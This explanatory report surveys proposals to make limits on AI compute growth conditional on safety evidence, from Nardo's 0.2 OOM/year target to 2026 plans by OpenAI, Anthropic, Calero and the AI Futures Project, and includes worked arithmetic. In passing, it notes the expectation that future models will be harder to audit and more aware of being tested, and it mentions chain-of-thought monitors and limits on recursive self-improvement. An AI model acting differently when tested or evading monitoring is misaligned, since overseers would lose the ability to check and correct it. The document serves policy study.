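# Tying permitted AI compute growth to safety milestones: triggers, adjustment rules and certification

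## Limits on compute growth and the idea of making them conditional

A conditional limit on compute growth is a proposed rule that would cap how much the computing power behind the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems may rise each year, and would loosen or tighten that cap when evidence specified in advance appears. The cap might rise faster if researchers learned to understand a model's inner workings well enough to pass an agreed test. It might rise more slowly or stop if a model showed a dangerous ability or caused a serious accident. Supporters want the speed of AI development to depend on how well people understand the systems they build. Earlier, simpler proposals capped computing power without such conditions.

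### Training compute and its growth

Developers train a modern AI model by running it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to improve its output. The usual unit for counting this computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP, according to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, about 5×10²⁵. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, well over a thousand times GPT-3. People who want to regulate AI care about these numbers because training compute tracks ability fairly well. Epoch AI attributes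 about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to greater scale.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, at a fairly steady rate. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold, and fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months. Much of the debate uses orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead. One OOM is a tenfold increase, so fivefold growth is about 0.7 OOM a year. The growth comes from running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better chips. Most of it reflects higher spending, since training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises only 49%.

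These figures are outside estimates. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting a line, on a logarithmic scale, to the models that ranked among the ten largest at their release. It checked the method by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth predicted a largest model of 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of GPT-4, fivefold growth predicted 3×10²⁵, and the estimate for GPT-4 itself falls between the two. But the estimated growth rate depends on the analyst's choices. Growth after 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family and 3.3-fold with them. Many developers also don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch had a figure for 44 of about 70 notable base models in 2023. Anyone enforcing a limit would need developers to report their compute, or a way to measure it.

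Training runs are also only part of an AI company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for experiments and other research, rather than for the final training runs of its models. A limit on the size of a single run does not restrict that larger share.

### A fixed ceiling and a limit on growth

The bluntest limit is a fixed ceiling on the FLOP anyone may use to train a model. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper addressed to that year's UK AI Safety Summit, proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time. A new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would enforce the ceiling and be the only organisation allowed to build above it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Above a lower line, the danger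 threshold, companies would have to convince a regulator that their models were safe. Most AI work falls below this threshold and would carry on as before. Compute is a practical thing to limit because large models need many expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and count.

A growth limit caps the yearly rise in compute but lets the level keep climbing. If the permitted rise is 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or about 58%, the largest lawful model after ten years could use a hundred times as much compute as at the start, whereas a fixed ceiling would still allow only the original amount. The ceiling is therefore stricter in the long run, but a growth limit spreads a given increase over more years and gives people time to adjust between steps.

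Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated if the rest of the field keeps growing. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", which face extra duties but are not banned. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, if trends held, about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with a plausible range for 2030 of 61 to 528. The first such model in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025. On that projection, a regulator who meant to oversee only a few of the largest models would have to oversee hundreds or keep raising the threshold. If the threshold were a ban, it would block more models each year, and the pressure to lift it would grow.

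Miotti expected the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling to need revision, because new algorithms make a model more capable for the same number of FLOP. MAGIC would revise the ceiling over time, and the treaty's signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changes. Even this fixed ceiling therefore requires someone to decide, based on some evidence, when to change it.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

The clearest unconditional limit on growth comes from *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. It proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo modelled this on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which governments and campaigners could support before they agreed on how to meet it. For the same reason, Nardo attached no particular policy or official justification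 to the target, so that people who favoured different policies for different reasons could all support it.

The permitted size F of a training run in year Y follows from a short formula:

log₁₀ F(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

In 2022 the second term is zero and the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Each later year adds 0.2 to the exponent, which multiplies the limit by 1.58. Some rows of Nardo's table follow, with a right-hand column that compares the limits with Epoch AI's estimates for real models.

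| Year | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Real models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.98×10²³ | GPT-3 (3×10²³) fits |
| 2022 | 1.00×10²⁴ | the anchor year |
| 2023 | 1.58×10²⁴ | GPT-4 is about 13 times too large |
| 2026 | 6.31×10²⁴ | Grok 4 is about 80 times too large |
| 2030 | 3.98×10²⁵ | GPT-4 fits; Gemini Ultra still does not |
| 2036 | 6.31×10²⁶ | the first year in which Grok 4 fits |
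| 2050 | 3.98×10²⁹ | |

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested the figure of 0.2 OOM a year. It matches the growth rate of machine learning compute before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and implies a doubling every 18 months. Nardo took the actual trend to be 0.5 OOM a year, which gives a 100,000-fold increase in ten years; at the target rate, that increase would take 25 years. Nardo argues that faster growth would bring little benefit because the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT. Epoch AI now estimates the trend at 0.7 OOM a year, so the gap between trend and target is wider than it looked in 2023.

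The target is also only slightly above the rate at which hardware improves. On Epoch AI's figures, AI chips have gained about 0.17 OOM a year in performance per dollar since 2023, while the target permits compute to grow by 0.2 OOM a year. A developer that bought average chips and trained for the same length of time could therefore raise spending on its largest run by only about 6% a year before reaching the limit. Costs now rise 3.5-fold a year, so the target would mainly slow the growth of spending.

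Nardo anchors the limit to 2022 rather than to the size models have reached when governments strike a deal, because the later starting point would let anyone who wants a looser limit gain by stalling. If real models grow by 0.7 OOM a year and the limit by 0.2, each year of delay raises every later limit by 0.5 OOM, or about threefold. A past date, declared before bargaining starts, removes that incentive.

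It also has a drawback, which Nardo acknowledged: GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit, so the target amounted to a moratorium on anything larger until 2029. (Nardo's date, 29 March 2029, rests on an estimate of 2.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2×10²⁵ brings it forward by about nine months, so modest measurement errors matter a good deal when the limit rises slowly.) A commenter objected that companies without a GPT-4 of their own would never agree to be second-class until 2029. The post's defence was that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The commenter replied that those powers could threaten everyone else, and that OpenAI could not. The objection has grown stronger with time, because adopting the 2022 anchor in late 2026 would bar the leading companies from training anything as large as their current models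 for about nine years, and the anchor resembles a ban more closely as models grow further beyond it.

Nardo deliberately left open how to measure a training run but offered a proxy, the "effective training footprint". It starts from the FLOP in the training run. A model built by further training of an older one inherits the older model's footprint, and a system assembled from several models has the sum of their footprints, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a run into pieces. A major algorithmic advance that cuts the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor multiplies the footprint by the same factor. This last rule adds judgement to a scheme that otherwise follows a calendar, because someone has to decide which advances are major and what factor to apply for each.

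### Replies that point towards conditions

Nothing that anybody learns between 2020 and 2050 changes the limit in Nardo's formula. Two replies under the post would have changed that.

One commenter proposed limiting results instead of FLOP, so that average performance on a basket of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) could rise by no more than a set percentage a year. This would cover gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from scale. A respondent compared the basket to the one economists use to measure inflation, and guessed that the best design would still limit training compute but adjust the limit according to the basket, lowering it if models began to improve faster for the same FLOP. The first commenter later noticed that developers could get around a benchmark limit by moving into fields the basket does not cover.

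Something like this basket now exists in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 a year for models of the older kind. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute over the same years as one steady trend. A basket rule would have called for a tighter limit after the change, while Nardo's line would have stayed where it was.

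In the other reply, the writer liked the idea of delaying GPT-4 until 2029 but asked what the case was for a fixed exponential increase, and preferred "a moratorium until some measure of progress of understanding". The writer pointed out that climate targets do not include a set temperature rise per decade. Under this proposal, no compute growth would be permitted until researchers showed that they understood their models better. The writer did not say how to measure understanding or who would judge it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed similar limits, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

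### The parts of a conditional scheme

Any scheme of this kind must specify what it limits, what evidence counts, how the evidence changes the limit, who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and who can step in when the rule fails. The two proposals from 2023 differ greatly on these points.

| Part | What it does | Nardo's target | Miotti's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited quantity | It fixes what the rule counts and caps. | Footprint of any one model | FLOP used to train any one system |
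| Evidence | It names the facts that can move the limit. | None | Advances in algorithms; proof of safety |
| Adjustment rule | It turns the evidence into a new limit. | Plus 0.2 OOM every year | MAGIC's judgement |
| Certifier | This person or body declares whether the evidence meets the stated condition. | None | MAGIC, or regulators it approves |
| Override | It lets somebody suspend the rule or halt development in an emergency. | None | A "kill switch" for training runs and released models |

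Two bills in the US Congress include some of these parts, but neither limits how fast compute may grow. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its adjustment rule is unusually rigid. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act's override would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

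The closest any bill comes to a conditional limit is the pause in Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for safety and model review. That condition is easier to verify than progress in understanding AI, but meeting it is weaker evidence that the next model is safe. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, reports that the pause would apply from 10²⁵ operations and that neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on the bill by early November 2026.

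All of these limits remain proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), published on 1 December, relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. There is also no known treaty or law in another country that limits the growth of training compute, though the evidence for this is weaker than the congressional record is for the United States.

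## Conditional limits proposed in 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed that developers hold back their most powerful models until safety work catches up. Felipe Calero, who writes about AI policy, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, have proposed their own schemes. Unlike Nardo's formula, all these schemes would tie a limit to evidence, but most would limit something other than the growth of training compute. Anthropic has begun to act on several parts of its chief executive's plan, for example by adopting a short waiting period and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other schemes remain proposals.

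### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out his plan on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a common limit and to commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. Further limits would follow in the same way. The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

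A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score a model, researchers run it on text that they kept out of its training data and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity 2.83, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had to choose among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction. A model that foresaw every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

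Developers work to reduce this same quantity during pretraining, when a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that later stages, such as rewarding the model for success on particular tasks, mostly draw out abilities it already has. He supports this view with OpenAI scores that the company had previously kept private.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to the score |
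|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

(The probabilities are geometric means. They follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the usual convention.)

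The gains in the third column look small compared with the change in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity is therefore a weaker guide to where to set a limit. A regulator who wanted to prevent models from designing pathogens, for example, could not work out the score at which they would become able to do so. Pachocki expects another set of major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is about as far below 0.76 as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them.

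His urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive once it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining itself could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would speed up enough to match it. He is extrapolating from one field to another, and he concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. He attributes OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 mostly to earlier research and investment in computing, and partly to automation.

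Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as the thing to limit, because it registers better algorithms as well as bigger runs. Nardo's footprint rule needs somebody to adjust for such algorithms, whereas a perplexity score includes the effect of every improvement in pretraining automatically. If a new algorithm reached the same score with half the FLOP, the largest run that stayed within the limit would also halve. A perplexity limit could therefore reduce the permitted training compute over time without ever mentioning compute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. (The employee was speaking in a personal capacity.)

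A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor, and loosening it would mean lowering that floor. Pachocki describes only loosening the limit, with no provision for tightening it after an accident. His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour.

The developers themselves would agree on the limits. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki also gives no first limit or date. He does not name the "other measurements" that would accompany perplexity.

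### Four weaknesses of perplexity

Pachocki concedes that different companies' scores on the measure are hard to compare, since each company uses its own test text and mix of training data. Microsoft's AI chief has also said that the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki also concedes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and that the figures are a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

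A model's log-perplexity also depends on how it divides text into tokens. A model with a total error of 1,000 on a document scores 1.0 if it reads the document as 1,000 tokens and 1.11 if it reads it as 900 longer tokens, although it predicts the whole text equally well in both cases. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A binding limit would also create an incentive problem. Companies now want low scores, but under a limit, a company close to the floor would benefit from a higher score. It could raise its score by training on data unlike the test text, so the scheme's administrator would need a test broad enough to make that difficult.

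Perplexity also misses advances made outside pretraining. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI graph as showing that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through the reasoning models, which mattered far more. Mowshowitz still thinks the score is useful as one measure among several, and pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

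Another weakness is that the lowest possible score is unknown, because nobody knows how much of any text is unpredictable. If the unavoidable part of the log-perplexity on some test is 0.5, a model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of the avoidable error. If the unavoidable part is 0.6, the same improvement removes half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so equally spaced limits would permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

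The remaining problem is that predicting text is not itself a task anyone cares about. Google DeepMind researchers have made the related point that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki replies that the score matters because improvements in it tend to produce new abilities, including ones that nobody yet tests for. A general warning of that kind could help a company decide whether it may build its next model, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release.

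### Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits"

Eight days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, put the idea in broader terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, may become. They go further than Pachocki, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want it to want, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limit.

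The limit would rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows and as human capabilities grow, though Altman and Brockman offer no way to measure human capabilities. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do, which has become harder as models have improved.

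Altman and Brockman favour basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and call it OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity suits Pachocki's aim better than theirs. It can rank models against each other, but OpenAI has published no human score for comparison, so the figures do not show how far a model exceeds people. A limit defined "relative to people" would need another measure, which Altman and Brockman do not specify.

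Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would write the shared standards, whose interpretation would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", while society would decide how far AI should ultimately exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language news report, observes that the plan relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. It also reports The Next Web's criticism that OpenAI does not say where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

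OpenAI's stated reason for wanting shared standards makes the missing verifier a serious gap. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules. A common limit that nobody verifies would leave OpenAI with the same uncertainty.

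### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He wants a law, and outlined possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman's essay. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

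The outline has five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) gives their content:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and government could block any that it judged unsafe.
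3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fourth and most specific principle would require a company that trained a powerful new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post sceptical of the plan. The delay would keep the cycle of automated research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

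Amodei's default wait would end after a set time, without the company having to prove anything. A qualified agency could use evidence to extend the wait but not to shorten it. This is nearly the reverse of Pachocki's plan, in which the limit holds until somebody shows enough progress to lift it. If the agency were slow or understaffed, Amodei's wait would expire, whereas Pachocki's limit would stay in place.

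A waiting period limits how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year, however fast AI research becomes. With a 60-day wait, at most six models a year could each help to build the next, and with a 90-day wait, at most four. The wait has a larger effect as development speeds up. If building a successor takes a year, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. These figures assume that research stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models would continue it, so the slowdown would be smaller.

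Anthropic already follows a shorter version. Freedom Bunker reports that after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones, although the model may do safety work in the meantime. On the same assumptions, that rule would permit 26 generations a year, so it gives staff some time to inspect each model but would barely restrain a fast cycle. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Amodei called the six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer, which helps explain why he wants every company to be under the same legal duty.

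The fifth principle is closest to the OpenAI proposals. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, Diario TI reports, and both companies want developers to demonstrate better safety before they cross certain thresholds. They differ mainly on who decides. Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

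Amodei calls his text an early outline, and it leaves much unresolved. A legally required wait needs a definition of when a new model is much more capable than its predecessor, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by releasing improvements in small steps. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and doubts that a rule could stop a determined company from gaming the assessments. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

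Others found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, responded by renewing his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. He and Amodei disagree largely about whether anyone can build such systems safely. Amodei says he believes it is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain this belief, or why he expects Anthropic would notice if the belief were wrong.

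### Calero's cap on research compute

None of these three plans directly restricts companies' research compute. Felipe Calero, writing as felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes it the main target. Final training runs use only about 10% of an AI company's research compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year, and most new algorithms come from the rest. Calero would cap each company's total research compute per year, counting the FLOP of every activity, including failed runs.

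A company could raise its cap by winning approval for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to pay for safety research, because that work would earn them more compute for all their research. The authority could also tighten the restrictions if evidence of danger grew.

Calero also proposes a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, starting at a level high enough to spare small companies, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute a year, 10 of them on its largest training run, and the cap on research compute is 100. Without a limit on single runs, the company could cut its experiments, put nearly everything into one run almost ten times as large as its previous largest, and still obey the cap.

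Calero thinks a cap suits dangers that arrive suddenly at some level of ability, such as losing control of a model, because it keeps companies below a known quantity of computing. He thinks a tax is better for harm that grows gradually, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to, because it lets the most valuable uses continue at a higher price. Under a cap, the authority knows how much computing companies will use but not what the restriction will cost the industry, and under a tax the reverse is true. For mass unemployment, he proposes a separate tax on the use of the most capable models.

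He prefers slowing down to pausing because, he argues, safety work is most productive in a "critical window" when models are close to a dangerous ability but do not yet have it. Researchers can then study something like the real problem. A six-month pause that begins and ends before the window adds no time inside it. It may shorten that time, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and leave an overhang, which is unused potential that developers can exploit quickly once the restriction ends.

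A limit that lasts through the window does gain time, but the overhang still makes it harder to enforce. At the rate of chip improvement that Epoch AI estimates, a training run of a fixed size would cost about a seventh as much after five years, even without better algorithms. Many more companies and countries could then afford to break the limit. This is one reason Calero wants caps that rise gradually. He still thinks a pause could be right if, for example, harm jumps as ability grows, or there is no good early sign that a dangerous ability is near.

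Research compute is harder to police than a single training run, because companies spread it over many jobs. A company might record experiments as "inference", the ordinary running of finished models for customers. Calero suggests a rough check that subtracts the computing used for customers from all the computing the company owns, but this helps only if the company reports customer use honestly. A company might also split into several legal entities to multiply its allowance, so the rule would have to count related entities together. A cap on each company would restrain only those that had reached it, while followers caught up.

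Calero expects some central body to set and adjust the restrictions, though he also raises the possibility of automatic circuit-breakers. He leaves open where the caps should be set, what the tax rates should be, who would approve a safety case and when the restrictions should end. He is not convinced that a slowdown is desirable now or ever will be, but he argues that governments should work out how to do it well in case they need to.

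### The AI Futures Project's ceilings

The AI Futures Project published two ideas in August 2026. One would set shares of compute and adjust them according to measurements of what AI systems can do. A share limits absolute growth only if the total is also limited. If an activity were allowed 10% of all compute and the total tripled, the compute for that activity could triple too.

The other idea is a ceiling on risk, for example 1% a month. This is the most direct of the limits in that it applies to the danger itself rather than to something associated with it. The example is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. A risk ceiling also requires a credible estimate of the risk, whereas a company can compute FLOP and perplexity.

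In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on capability that moves over time. Like Pachocki's limit, it would restrict what models can do, regardless of how much computing went into them. Critics object that the plan lacks procedures for deciding when to move the ceiling.

### Which proposals limit the growth of training compute

Only Calero's plan directly limits training compute, through its backstop on individual runs. The backstop would limit yearly growth if the authority raised it gradually on a schedule, as he suggests a cap might work. The conditional part of his plan, the reward for an approved safety case, applies to research compute. Pachocki's limit could indirectly slow the growth of training compute, because larger runs usually predict text better. Amodei's waiting period would let a company increase its training compute without limit, provided it waited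 before using each new model to build another.

| Proposal | What it limits | Evidence that moves the limit | Who decides | Limits yearly growth in training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measures | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI loosens it | Developers jointly; no verifier named | Only indirectly |
| Altman and Brockman | Intelligence relative to people | Confidence in safety and growth in human capabilities loosen it | Developers jointly, and ultimately society | Only indirectly |
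| Amodei, fourth principle | How soon a new model may help build its successor | An agency's judgement can extend the wait | Congress and an agency | No |
| Amodei, fifth principle | Further advances in capability | Meeting safety thresholds permits them | A law | Only indirectly |
| Calero | Each company's yearly research compute, with a cap on single training runs | An approved safety case loosens the research cap; evidence of danger can tighten the restrictions | A central body, not yet specified | Yes, if the cap on single runs rises on a schedule |
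| AI Futures Project, August | Shares of compute; level of risk | Capability measurements; estimates of risk | Not settled here | Not directly |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Capability | The ceiling moves over time | Critics find no clear procedure | Only indirectly |

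## How evidence is turned into a permitted growth rate

The 2026 proposals name evidence that should move a limit, but none gives the arithmetic for moving it. A simple way to supply the arithmetic is to take Nardo's fixed rise of 0.2 OOM a year and let the number vary. If g is the growth allowance, meaning the yearly rise that the rule permits, then

next year's limit = this year's limit × 10^g

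An allowance of 0.2 multiplies the limit by 1.58, an allowance of 0.4 multiplies it by 2.5, and an allowance of zero freezes it. Evidence changes the allowance:

new g = old g + credit for certified milestones − penalty for adverse evidence

Whatever the sum comes to, g stays between a floor and a maximum. Calero's reason for having a maximum is that nobody knows at what level a dangerous ability will appear, so growth should be slow enough for tests to catch the ability as it emerges. A floor of zero lets the rule stop growth, but only a negative floor lets it lower the compute limit.

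### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, the limit on a single training run starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and the allowance starts at 0.2. The allowance can range from 0 to 0.4. Each certified milestone raises it by 0.2, and each serious incident lowers it by 0.4.

During the first year, researchers pass an agreed test of how well they understand a model's inner workings, so the allowance for year two is 0.4. No new evidence appears in year two, and the allowance stays at 0.4. In year three, a model causes a serious incident, which cuts the allowance for year four to zero. The developer repairs the fault during year four, an assessor certifies the repair as a milestone, and the allowance rises to 0.2.

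| Year | Growth allowance (OOM) | Conditional limit (FLOP) | Fixed 0.2 OOM a year (FLOP) | Unrestricted fivefold growth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0×10²⁷ | 1.0×10²⁷ | 1.0×10²⁷ |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6×10²⁷ | 1.6×10²⁷ | 5.0×10²⁷ |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0×10²⁷ | 2.5×10²⁷ | 2.5×10²⁸ |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0×10²⁸ | 4.0×10²⁷ | 1.3×10²⁹ |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0×10²⁸ | 6.3×10²⁷ | 6.3×10²⁹ |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6×10²⁸ | 1.0×10²⁸ | 3.1×10³⁰ |

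The five allowances add up to 1.2, so the limit ends at 10^28.2, or about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP. That is 58% above the fixed limit and about 1/200 of the compute reached under unrestricted growth. Most of the restraint therefore comes from having any limit. Five years at the maximum allowance would end at 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1/30 of the unrestricted level.

The year at zero stops the limit from rising but does not reverse earlier growth. After the incident, any developer could still train a model as large as the one that caused it. If the incident suggested that models of that size were inherently dangerous, the authority would need a negative allowance. One year at −0.4 would return the limit to 4×10²⁷ FLOP.

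### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A FLOP limit does not account for gains from better algorithms and training data. Researchers include these gains in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given score, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

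If efficiency improves threefold a year, it improves 243-fold (3⁵) over five years. A fixed limit of 0.2 OOM a year lets training compute grow tenfold over the same period, so effective compute still grows about 2,400-fold. It grows about 3,900-fold in the worked illustration and about 760,000-fold with unrestricted compute.

A threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is 0.48 OOM, so developers who now add 0.7 OOM of compute a year are adding about 1.18 OOM of effective compute. If algorithms keep improving at that pace, the limit of 0.2 OOM a year cuts the growth of compute by 71% but the growth of effective compute by only 42%.

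Threefold a year is near the bottom of the current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divided the fall in the price of running open models on benchmarks by the fall in hardware prices, which gave about threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

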